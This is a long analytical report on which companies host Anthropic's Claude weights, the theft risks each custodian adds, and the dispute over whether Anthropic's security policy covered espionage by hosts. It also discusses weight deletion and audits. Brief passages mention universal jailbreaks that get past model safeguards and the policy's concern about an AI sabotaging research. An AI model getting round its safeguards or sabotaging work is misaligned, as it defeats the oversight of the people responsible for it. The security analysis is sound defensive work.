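Even where a building is used only by Anthropic, Fluidstack also works for other customers. Its website lists Meta, which develops competing models. It is unknown whether the same Fluidstack engineers or administration tools serve both companies. If they do, a single stolen login could give an attacker a way into both companies' machines.

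Anthropic can get a huge dedicated cluster from an experienced operator, without hiring a startup. Amazon built Project Rainier with Anthropic and runs it with Amazon's own security systems. Fluidstack's sites give Anthropic more control than Rainier does, as well as independence from companies that sell rival models. Both are valuable, but they make the weights safer only if Anthropic uses the control well.

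A Fluidstack site could be safer than a shared cloud against remote attackers, but there isn't enough evidence that any of them is. Neither Anthropic nor Fluidstack mentioned security at the sites when they announced the plan in November 2025, and Hut 8 didn't describe any protection for the weights when it announced River Bend. Patel and colleagues note that Fluidstack has a gold rating in ClusterMax, a ranking of GPU clouds, but that is a general rating, not an audit of these buildings.

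Fluidstack mostly promotes its speed. On its website, it claims to build computing capacity "faster than anyone on the planet", and it aims to finish a 250-megawatt data center within six months of breaking ground. ServerNews' *Партнёр Anthropic — компания Fluidstack привлекла $830 млн с оценкой $7,5 млрд* (2026) reports that Fluidstack had $830 million of new funding in July 2026, at a valuation of $7.5 billion, so it can afford a serious security team. But fast construction leaves less time to vet staff and test the locks, and Anthropic has to make sure this work isn't cut when a site falls behind schedule.

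### Sites without Fluidstack

Anthropic has begun to arrange its own data centers. By February 2026 it had hired Tim Hughes from the data-center company Stack Infrastructure and Brett Rogers, who had spent six years building data centers at Google, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure*. By June it had more than a dozen preliminary agreements for US data centers totaling over 1 gigawatt. Those leases would give Anthropic direct control of the facilities' operations, *Anthropic turns to Google to back massive data center push* reports.

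The lease in Hawesville, Kentucky, followed in July. Anthropic will pay TeraWulf $19 billion over 20 years, and the first part of the campus should open in the second half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026). Without Fluidstack, one fewer company has staff who might reach the machines. TeraWulf is still the landlord, and it isn't public who will maintain the racks.

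In August, Anthropic announced another arrangement with the investment manager Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. They are setting up a company called Theseus Infrastructure, which will own new sites, initially in the United States. Anthropic will pay rent and cover the local electricity bill (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). Theseus will "develop, operate and lease" the data centers (Macquarie, 2026), so its staff may control access to the buildings even where Anthropic's own engineers run everything inside the racks. GIC's stake doesn't by itself give Singapore's government any access to Claude.

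## SpaceX and the smaller GPU clouds

In May 2026, SpaceX offered Anthropic a finished data center within weeks, while Anthropic's buildings in Louisiana and Kentucky will not be ready until 2027. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had bought Musk's AI laboratory xAI three months earlier. With xAI it got the Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and Grok, a family of models that competes with Claude.

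Anthropic has also signed contracts with smaller companies that rent out GPUs, including Nscale, Lambda and CoreWeave. Most of the capacity it has ordered from them doesn't exist yet.

### Why SpaceX had a data center to spare

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of power and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic was very short of chips at the time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, while the company had planned for tenfold growth, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

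SpaceX, by contrast, had computing capacity to spare. Colossus used less than half of its capacity during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Musk said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2, Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports. Bloomberg found another reason for the lease, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of network delays and mismatched chips.

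Those faults matter much more for training than for serving. During training, all the chips exchange results at every step, so a slow connection or an older chip delays the rest. When a model answers customers, each group of chips runs its own copy independently of the others. Colossus 1 contains three kinds of Nvidia chip, the H100, H200 and GB200, according to TechInformed's *anthropic turns to spacex for claude capacity*. This mixture is awkward for training one very large model across several sites, but it can serve Claude well.

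Anthropic extended the deal two weeks later. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, posted on 20 May that the company would add GB200 chips in Colossus 2 throughout June, as HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports.

### From $45 billion to $120.5 billion

In June, SpaceX put the price at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or about $45 billion in total, for roughly 325,000 GPUs across the two sites. By September, the maximum total in Anthropic's confidential draft S-1 was $84.5 billion, according to Reuters. The public version raised it to $120.5 billion, over terms extending into 2029. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

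Neither company appears to have said where the additional capacity is. At the June price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 GPUs, or fewer if the newer chips cost more. Colossus 1 has only about 220,000. Much of the rest is probably at Colossus 2 or at a SpaceX site that neither company has named.

The $120.5 billion is a maximum, and Anthropic may pay far less. Neither side can cancel the first agreement until January 2027 or the second until March 2027. After that, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' written notice. The first could therefore end as early as April or the start of May 2027, and the second between the end of May and the end of June. Anthropic's main contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no such exit. The amended S-1 of 10 November left the SpaceX terms unchanged, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones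 a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

### Is Claude running at Colossus?

SpaceX's accounts are good evidence that much of the capacity is already working. An unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than the US government did. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates that the payments averaged about $1.68 billion a month. That is above the June price and just over half of the full price, as expected while SpaceX was still delivering machines.

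Anthropic said in May that it would use Colossus 1 to improve service for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, and it immediately raised their usage limits. In his post about Colossus 2, Brown thanked Musk and his team for helping to find "good homes for the Claudes". The weights are almost certainly in Memphis, but this is an inference, because these statements were mostly about plans. Anthropic was short of chips, so it is very unlikely to have spent $1.68 billion a month on machines it left idle.

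An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hypothetical 2-terabyte Claude model would need at least 25 of them, or 32 if Anthropic used whole servers of eight. At 32 chips per copy, Colossus 1 could hold almost 7,000 copies of the model.

It is less clear whether Anthropic also trains Claude there. The announcement was about subscribers, and the mixed chips at Colossus 1 are better suited to serving models than to training them. The newer GB200s at Colossus 2 would be more useful for training, and Anthropic pools its computing capacity across all its work. It could therefore plausibly train Claude at Colossus 2, which would put unreleased models there, but neither company appears to have confirmed this.

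### The company that develops Grok

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, but each had a large cloud business, with established rules for keeping staff away from customers' data, long before Claude existed. SpaceX had only just started renting computers to other AI developers. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), Anthropic's contracts are with SpaceX.AI LLC, the renamed xAI, so Anthropic is renting computers from the company that develops Grok.

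Claude and Grok share the Colossus 2 site. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 there and had given Anthropic access to capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. The two models may be in separate halls, on separate networks, with different technicians, but neither company appears to have described such separation. Colossus 1 should be easier to isolate because Anthropic rents all of it.

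Anthropic expected access to Colossus 1 within a month of the announcement, which left little time to replace the logins, badges and management software that xAI had set up for its own engineers. The companies may have started this work before May or finished it later.

As a rival of Anthropic, SpaceX could use Claude's weights to study how Claude works and to generate unlimited answers for training its own model. In August, Musk temporarily renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". In November, Mike Nicolls, the president of SpaceX's AI division, told employees that they were falling behind Anthropic.

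SpaceX would be taking a large risk if it stole Claude's weights. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company now makes more than half its money by renting computing power to those two customers. If anyone discovered a theft, SpaceX could lose both of them and face an expensive lawsuit. An individual engineer might weigh the risk differently, especially one who planned to leave for another lab. There is no public evidence that anyone at SpaceX has tried to copy Claude.

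### Who administers the machines

SpaceX owns the data centers and, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, the GPUs. It calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that they cover processors, storage and high-speed networking as well as GPUs. Anthropic probably keeps at least an encrypted copy of the weights in that storage, because fetching terabytes from another city whenever a server restarted would be slow.

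We don't know who administers the servers. SpaceX may rent them out as "bare metal", meaning Anthropic installs all the software, including the operating system, and SpaceX's engineers have no login. Or SpaceX may run a layer of cloud software underneath Anthropic's, as Amazon and Microsoft do. Bare metal would keep more of SpaceX's staff away from the weights. Even then, SpaceX's technicians could reach the racks, and SpaceX might control the network and the servers' management controllers, so it is a custodian under either arrangement.

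Neither company appears to have said publicly how it protects Claude's weights at Colossus. The chips in Colossus 1 are older than Vera Rubin, so they lack its rack-wide confidential computing. We don't know whether Anthropic uses attestation there, or where it keeps the keys.

The contracts may contain answers to some of these questions, but SpaceX hasn't filed them. When the US securities regulator asked about this in May, SpaceX replied that the agreements were ordinary business and that it didn't depend on them, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic's S-1 shows a longer commitment than the one SpaceX described in June. The later terms don't make the security clauses public either.

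### What Musk has said about taking the capacity back

Musk's opinion of Anthropic, his tenant, has improved considerably. In February 2026 he called its AI "misanthropic and evil". In May, after meeting the company's senior staff, he wrote that nobody had set off his "evil detector" and that Claude would probably be good if the company kept examining itself critically.

He has been more consistent about wanting to be able to end the deal. On 28 May he described it as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on both sides, and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term so that it could reclaim the machines if its own demand grew. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026), also mentions "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives".

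In July, Musk promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). On 11 November, an account on X circulated notes from a meeting between Anthropic and analysts. According to the notes, which neither company has confirmed, the SpaceX deal would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, Infobae reports. A week later, at a New York Times conference, he said that Anthropic was highly likely to keep renting and wanted much more, perhaps another 10 gigawatts, though no contract for that has appeared.

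Musk's remarks suggest that he is more likely to end the lease for business reasons than for ideological ones. But they are a weak guarantee. Anthropic's real protection is the period in which SpaceX can't give notice, which starts to run out in January. Anthropic could also leave, since much of its capacity from other suppliers arrives in 2027.

### Removing the weights when a lease ends

If Anthropic leaves Colossus, the machines stay there. SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, so the team that trains Grok could be the next to use a disk that once held Claude's weights.

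Switching off the machines clears the copies in the chips, but stored files are harder to erase. A server may keep the weights on its own disk to restart quickly, while the site's shared storage holds another copy and may back it up automatically. Deleting a file often removes only the disk's record of its location, leaving the data in place until something overwrites it.

A better method is to encrypt the weights and destroy the key. If Anthropic destroys the key to the weights at Colossus, every encrypted file there becomes useless at once, including any forgotten backups. Anthropic could do this from San Francisco, even if SpaceX had already locked it out of the building. It would need a separate key for each host, or it would also lose access to its copies elsewhere.

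The method fails if anyone else has a copy of the key, or if the software ever wrote the weights to a disk unencrypted. Training makes the second problem more likely because it produces many checkpoints. Anthropic would have to overwrite those disks completely or have them shredded. It also has to do this for smaller numbers of disks throughout the lease, since a site with tens of thousands of servers will regularly replace broken disks. A technician who takes one home instead of destroying it might have part of a model.

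Ninety days should be enough to do all this if the two companies part on good terms. Anthropic can also ask SpaceX to certify that it has destroyed particular disks, but a certificate can't prove that nobody copied the weights first. The companies haven't published any terms on deletion, so we don't know whether Anthropic may send its own people to check.

### Nscale, Lambda, CoreWeave and AMD

The smaller deals are still worth tens of billions of dollars. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

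| Supplier | Amount | Location | Is the capacity live? | Are Claude's weights there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | Monarch campus, West Virginia | No; expected in late 2027 | No |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Nueces County, Texas, for most of it | Probably not in Texas; unknown for the rest | Probably not in Texas; unknown elsewhere |
| CoreWeave | Reportedly $6.8 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
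| AMD (hardware only) | Expected to exceed $20 billion | Unknown | No; first capacity in 2027 | No |

Nscale is a British company that Josh Payne founded in May 2024, after co-founding a business that supplied infrastructure for cryptocurrency mining. It will provide Anthropic with about 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic pays only as Nscale delivers capacity that passes its checks, and can leave if Nscale misses its targets.

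Nscale is a much younger company than SpaceX, but the Vera Rubin NVL72 racks it will use could protect the weights better than the hardware at Colossus 1. Anthropic would still depend on Nscale to vet its own staff. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns in the S-1 that attackers could use a false identity to get a job at Anthropic. They could try the same at a young company that is hiring quickly for a new site.

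Lambda's largest project for Anthropic is at Hut 8's Texas campus. When Anthropic filed its S-1 in October, either side could still cancel $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda didn't secure the lease on its facility in time, so the machines were very unlikely to be running already. The other $6.4 billion or so could be for a different site, and some of that capacity might be live.

CoreWeave is the most likely of these companies to hold a copy of Claude today, but only because it already runs many data centers full of Nvidia chips and might not have to build a new one. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic in a press release but left it out of its securities filings. No site or start date is known, so there isn't enough evidence to infer that CoreWeave holds the weights.

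AMD's role is closer to Nvidia's. It will supply its MI450 chips in racks called Helios, and it has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. AMD doesn't need the weights to do either. Whoever runs the building where Anthropic puts the racks will hold the weights, and nobody has named that company. Anthropic already lists AMD GPUs among the chips in its computing system, so it may be using some outside this agreement.

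Anthropic has also signed a $10 billion deal for capacity in Norway with Volta Infra Holdings, a startup founded in January 2026. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* counts dozens of contracts, including with data-center startups and former cryptocurrency miners. When demand exceeds the capacity it has reserved, Anthropic also rents machines for short periods at higher prices. Some of these companies probably hold copies of Claude now, and others may have held copies that Anthropic has since had to remove, but Anthropic doesn't publish their names.

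## Does Anthropic's security policy cover the companies that host Claude?

The hosts' public promises mostly cover customers' data, not Claude's weights. Anthropic made a broader promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on the safeguards its models need. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the RSP committed Anthropic to protecting the weights of its most capable models from a list of attackers that included corporate espionage teams. Amazon and Google held those weights while building rival models, so in November 2025 a critic asked whether the promise covered them too. Two Anthropic employees replied without settling the question, and the list is no longer in the policy.

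### The attackers on Anthropic's list

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard required the weights to be "highly protected" against most attackers, and in version 2.2 of the policy Anthropic named the ones it had in mind:

- It had to protect the weights from hacktivists, criminal hackers and cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees" (with exceptions), and state programs that attack many targets with familiar techniques.
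- It did not have to protect them from state programs that single Anthropic out. It also excluded about ten other groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days, software flaws that nobody has yet had a chance to fix.

Anthropic left out the strongest groups because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm those groups could already do. This reasoning makes sense for the main danger ASL-3 addressed, that Claude might help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. A government with its own weapons scientists gains little from such help. The reasoning works less well for a rival AI company, which would want the weights for its own research.

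The standard also had a clause on "third-party environments", which required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the other requirements even on a partner's systems, where the safeguards might differ. Amazon's Bedrock is one example. The clause did not relax the requirements for hosts, so the same list of attackers applied in Amazon's data centers as in Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic did not have to publish the document.

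Anthropic had to restrict a model's deployment and its own further scaling if it couldn't show that it met the standard's requirements. In version 2.1, Anthropic also promised to delete a model's weights if no interim measure could protect them adequately.

### The footnote that changed in May 2025

The exceptions for employees are in a footnote, which Anthropic rewrote on 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4. In the old footnote, Anthropic promised to deal with "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", without defining either phrase.

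The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Any other insider is a basic insider, regardless of skill. After the change, Anthropic promised strong protection from basic insiders but no particular level of protection from sophisticated ones, who would find it easiest to reach the weights.

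In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained the change. The weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, is more likely than theft to lead to such widespread use. The "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model therefore added little to the risk. ASL-3 also applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but there Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

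On its website, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision". The change was short, but it excluded from the ASL-3 standard the people best placed to steal the weights. It took effect before any model needed to meet that standard, so Anthropic never had to meet the stricter version.

### What Anthropic does to meet the standard

The fullest public account of the protections is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which accompanied Opus 4. Anthropic hadn't determined that the model needed ASL-3, but couldn't rule it out and applied the standard as a precaution. It added more than 100 security controls and described four in some detail:

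- Limits on outgoing data slow down any transfer from the computing environments that hold the weights, so that Anthropic has time to notice and block a theft. Anthropic called these limits "preliminary" and experimental. It expected to reach rates low enough to make an undetected theft very difficult only "over time", and thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.
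- Two-party control applies to any employee who needs access to the weights. The employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically.
- Employees' devices run only approved software.
- Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and every change needs a cryptographic signature.

At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected to need. It was still working to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls.

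The report covers the companies that host Claude in less detail. Anthropic considered six routes of attack and included attacks on cloud providers under supply chains. The physical route covers office break-ins, stolen devices and the coercion of employees, but not attacks on data centers, where nearly all copies of Claude run.

One entry in a table requires partners to have controls "equivalent" to Anthropic's own, including multi-factor login, code review by several people, access based on job role, checks that software is unaltered, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests (simulated attacks) and approval for access to deployed models. The list is substantial, and it is the best public evidence that Anthropic's requirements extend to hosts. It doesn't mention limits on outgoing data or the physical security of the machines, but Anthropic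 presents it as examples, so partners may have to do more. The entry doesn't name the partners or explain how Anthropic checks them.

An earlier set of plans, which Anthropic published in October 2024 and called non-binding, has the same emphasis. The plans include decoy files of fake weights to catch intruders, simulated attacks by outside experts posing as insiders, and sweeps of Anthropic's premises for hidden surveillance devices. The section on cloud security covers mistakes in how Anthropic sets up its cloud accounts, not the cloud company's staff.

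### Habryka's case that Anthropic broke its promise

Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where AI researchers often debate safety. On 18 November 2025, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Microsoft and Nvidia, he published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He had sent Anthropic a similar text a month or two earlier. His argument has four premises:

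1. Anthropic promised to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at its own hosts.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold weights covered by ASL-3 in many ordinary data centers.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved it, an espionage team there would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Anthropic probably has no cameras in the buildings and no access records that the host couldn't falsify.
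4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without great difficulty.

If all four are true, Anthropic was not highly protected against an attacker on its own list, and it was violating the policy.

The second premise was wrong about Microsoft. Habryka inferred from the launch in Foundry that the weights had gone to Microsoft's data centers, but Claude didn't run on Azure until June 2026. In a postscript he guessed, with little confidence, that Microsoft's weaker security had exposed the weights to many more attackers, and that guess fails for the same reason. He also relied on the long lists of cloud regions that offer Claude, which overstate the number of places with a copy. But his argument requires only one host with the weights, and Amazon and Google certainly both had them.

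The third premise is plausible, though nobody outside the companies can check it. To support the fourth, Habryka cited the paper on confidential computing by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and argued that most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice in data centers. Anthropic's 2025 plans are more direct evidence, because under them it would rely on its compute providers to secure the physical data center for the time being. Researchers have also shown that people with physical access to a server can sometimes defeat its hardware protections. AWS's Nitro System and Mantle would hinder an individual engineer, but AWS itself controls that software.

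Habryka didn't think a theft was likely. He estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of it, and about 6% that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. His uncertainty about whether such a team exists weakens his case a little, though a company that wanted one could hire one.

He wanted to know whether the RSP's commitments meant anything, and he didn't call Anthropic reckless. He had long thought its security promises were unrealistically ambitious, and he wasn't even sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

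### What Anthropic replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deploys models, and that cloud environments are "no different". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for any of the companies Habryka named and had never said it would treat them differently. He agreed that making an exception would have violated the policy, and said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

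Habryka then asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. He accepted that, if so, Anthropic was meeting its commitment. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also wrote publicly that the update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He said this was separate from Clinton's remarks about security at the cloud partners. He doubted that the hosts had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was at roughly its current level. He was mainly concerned about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought that stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat.

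### Can both replies be true?

Anthropic could apply the full standard at its hosts and still need an exception for them, so the replies don't necessarily conflict. It may trust each host as a company but not every person who works there. The host would then have to use controls equivalent to Anthropic's to stop outsiders and most of its own staff from stealing Claude. Nobody would have to stop the host's management, which controls the guards, the logs and the software that enforces the rules.

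This is a reasonable position, and perhaps the only practical one for a company that rents almost all its computers. But Anthropic hadn't written it in the policy. To find it there, a reader has to treat a Google executive as an "insider" at Anthropic, and the people in the discussion understood that word in at least three ways:

| Who is a "sophisticated insider"? | Does the exception cover a host's technician who can reach the racks? | Does it cover a theft ordered by a host's executive? |
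|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to systems that process weights (Habryka) | No | No |
| Anyone with such access, whoever employs them (Anthropic's position, as Habryka first understood it) | Yes | Yes |
| Anyone authorized to access the weights themselves (Karnofsky's later explanation) | No | Unclear |

The text mostly supports Habryka. The footnote explains the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justified the exception by saying that few employees could steal a model. The policy deals with partners in a separate clause. If the exception also covered everyone at a host who could reach the machines, the promise about espionage teams would fail where such a team was most likely to succeed. Habryka thought the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers he had asked expected 50 to 100.

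Anthropic's reading also has some support. Karnofsky cited the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose definition of an insider isn't limited to employees. Another participant searched RAND's report on securing weights and found one sentence that treats employees as just one example of insiders, though almost every other passage on the subject mentions only employees. The footnote itself refers to anyone with access to "systems that process model weights", which arguably includes a technician in a Google data center.

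Karnofsky then gave up part of that argument. He had taken the phrase to mean people authorized to access the weights, and even after asking colleagues he didn't know why the policy referred to systems instead. As he understood it, Anthropic must withstand attacks by a host's employees who have physical access to the machines but no permission to access the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but said he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka remained doubtful, and neither could prove the other wrong.

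Anthropic could have used another exception, for about ten non-state groups with a state's resources. Habryka rejected it because a host wouldn't need a new kind of attack to steal from its own building. But Anthropic excluded groups based on what they are capable of, not the method they use in a particular theft, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon can surely find zero-days. The reason for the exception also applies to them, since Claude would hardly help Google make a biological weapon. Habryka's better objection is that if these three companies qualify, so do many others, and the total soon passes ten. The exception also wouldn't cover a small host like Fluidstack.

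Habryka was therefore probably right that the policy, as written, covered espionage by a host. If so, Anthropic was probably in breach, because it relied on the hosts for physical security and never publicly claimed that it could withstand a theft ordered by their management. Anthropic could have complied by adding a sentence that excluded the hosts' management, but that would not have made the weights any safer.

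### Contracts, reputation and the chance of getting caught

Critics of the post argued on X that no host would try this. They said it would be a serious crime under US trade-secret law, executives could go to prison, and a company like Microsoft would lose far more than it could gain from a stolen model.

The contracts strengthen this argument. Google and Amazon are each due more than $100 billion from Anthropic, and a theft would presumably be a serious enough breach to let Anthropic leave its contract with Google. Both companies' Anthropic shares would also lose value. To run Claude secretly on a large scale, a host would need many engineers to know about it, and any of them could reveal it.

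Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best AI model, stealing Claude made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and the chance of getting caught was 10%. The theft would then be worth 3% of the company's value, so it would pay on average unless getting caught destroyed more than 30% of that value. He also pointed to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for what he thought was a much smaller gain.

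The calculation is useful mainly because it shows how much depends on detection. At a 50% chance of getting caught, a loss of 6% of the company's value would cancel the gain. But Habryka leaves out that the shareholders would receive most of the profit while the executives went to prison, which should make executives more cautious than his numbers suggest. On the other hand, a small group could study the weights for ideas without running Claude for customers, which would be much harder to detect. Google took more than a year and a half to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads from its own network.

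The critics are probably right that a host's management is very unlikely to approve a theft of the weights. But this doesn't answer Habryka's claim about the policy. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against certain groups if they tried to steal the weights, and it made no exception for groups that were unlikely to try.

### What version 3 requires of hosts

In the discussion, Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the text. He also doubted that so much detail was a good idea. Version 3.0, which Anthropic described as a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. The disputed text is gone from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and has no list of attackers in and out of scope for ASL-3, no definition of a sophisticated insider and no clause on third-party environments.

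In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections and links to the May 2025 announcement. The controls it required of partners then should still apply, or be replaced by something at least as strong. This is an inference, because the policy mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls" and says the specifics may change. Habryka's argument can't be repeated against the current version, which has no list of attackers to compare with the hosts.

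The policy now separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the stricter security is mostly in the recommendations. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends roughly RAND's SL4, the level meant to withstand state-sponsored groups, but itself commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends SL4 once AI can automate research on a large scale. At that stage, even malicious "employees and other insiders" with the highest level of access shouldn't gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. The phrase suggests that Anthropic doesn't limit "insiders" to employees, as Karnofsky had argued, but it still doesn't mention hosts.

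In one sentence of these recommendations, Anthropic says that companies bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Under such a regime, Anthropic could treat Google as a trusted host even though Google competes with it. Anthropic doesn't say how companies should treat each other until such a regime exists.

Three other parts of version 3.4 could affect hosts:

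- The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, must review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, to see whether they are consistent with it. This is the most direct control over new hosts, but the officer has less specific text to compare the contracts with than under version 2.2.
- Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It has to describe the security measures for each model the report covers, discuss how well they work and disclose noteworthy changes. It doesn't have to discuss hosts separately, and it can leave out information that its contracts with other companies require it to keep secret.
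- The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security and other work. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious and promises to report whether it meets them, but they aren't "hard commitments". In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched the "moonshot" research projects the Roadmap called for. The policy describes such projects as attempts to reach unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

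### Who checks

Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Anthropic has sometimes published its own failures. In October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short of its Responsible Scaling Policy, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. These were minor, and Anthropic would find it much harder to admit a security failure at a host, especially if its contract with the host was confidential.

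Several kinds of outside check exist, but none is designed to answer Habryka's question. About once a year, Anthropic has to hire a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic says the review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the officer had examined a host's contract without judging whether the host was safe.

Independent experts may also review the Risk Reports. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report covers a model that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the report leaves out so much that the public can't judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything in the report. But Anthropic selects them for their expertise in testing models for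 dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from inspecting a data center.

Anthropic holds general security certificates that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its first design for the controls, and that it regularly hires experts to attack its systems. These audits and tests cover Anthropic's own security program. Version 3.4 does not require outsiders to visit a host's data center or test whether the host's staff could access Claude's weights.

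## How adding custodians changes the risks of theft and lost access

Anthropic's policy doesn't require outsiders to test whether a host's staff could take Claude's weights, so every new host adds a risk that the public can't measure. A new host also makes Anthropic less dependent on the others. The table shows who the hosts were, or might have been, in early December 2026.

| Company | Role | Are Claude's weights there? | Stake in Anthropic | Builds rival models? |
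|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Owns the chips and runs the buildings and cloud software; runs Claude itself on Bedrock | Yes (documented) | About 9%, plus notes that could convert into another 11% | Yes |
| Google | Rents out TPUs in its own data centers; runs Claude itself on Google Cloud | Yes (documented) | At least 6.6% | Yes |
| Microsoft | Supplies the machines for Claude on Azure | Yes (documented) | Up to $5 billion promised in 2025; percentage not public | Yes |
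| SpaceX | Owns and runs the Colossus data centers | Almost certainly (inferred) | None known | Yes |
| Fluidstack | Runs data centers built for Anthropic | Probably (inferred) | None known | No |
| TeraWulf, Cipher Mining | Own buildings that Fluidstack leases | Unknown; depends on whether their staff can reach the racks | None known | No |
| CoreWeave, Lambda | Rent out Nvidia GPUs | Unknown | None known | No |

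### Between three and nine custodians

Three companies certainly hold Claude's weights, and SpaceX and Fluidstack probably do too, so the best estimate is five. If all four companies in the last two rows also hold them, the count is nine. It could be higher, because Anthropic also rents machines for short periods from companies it doesn't name.

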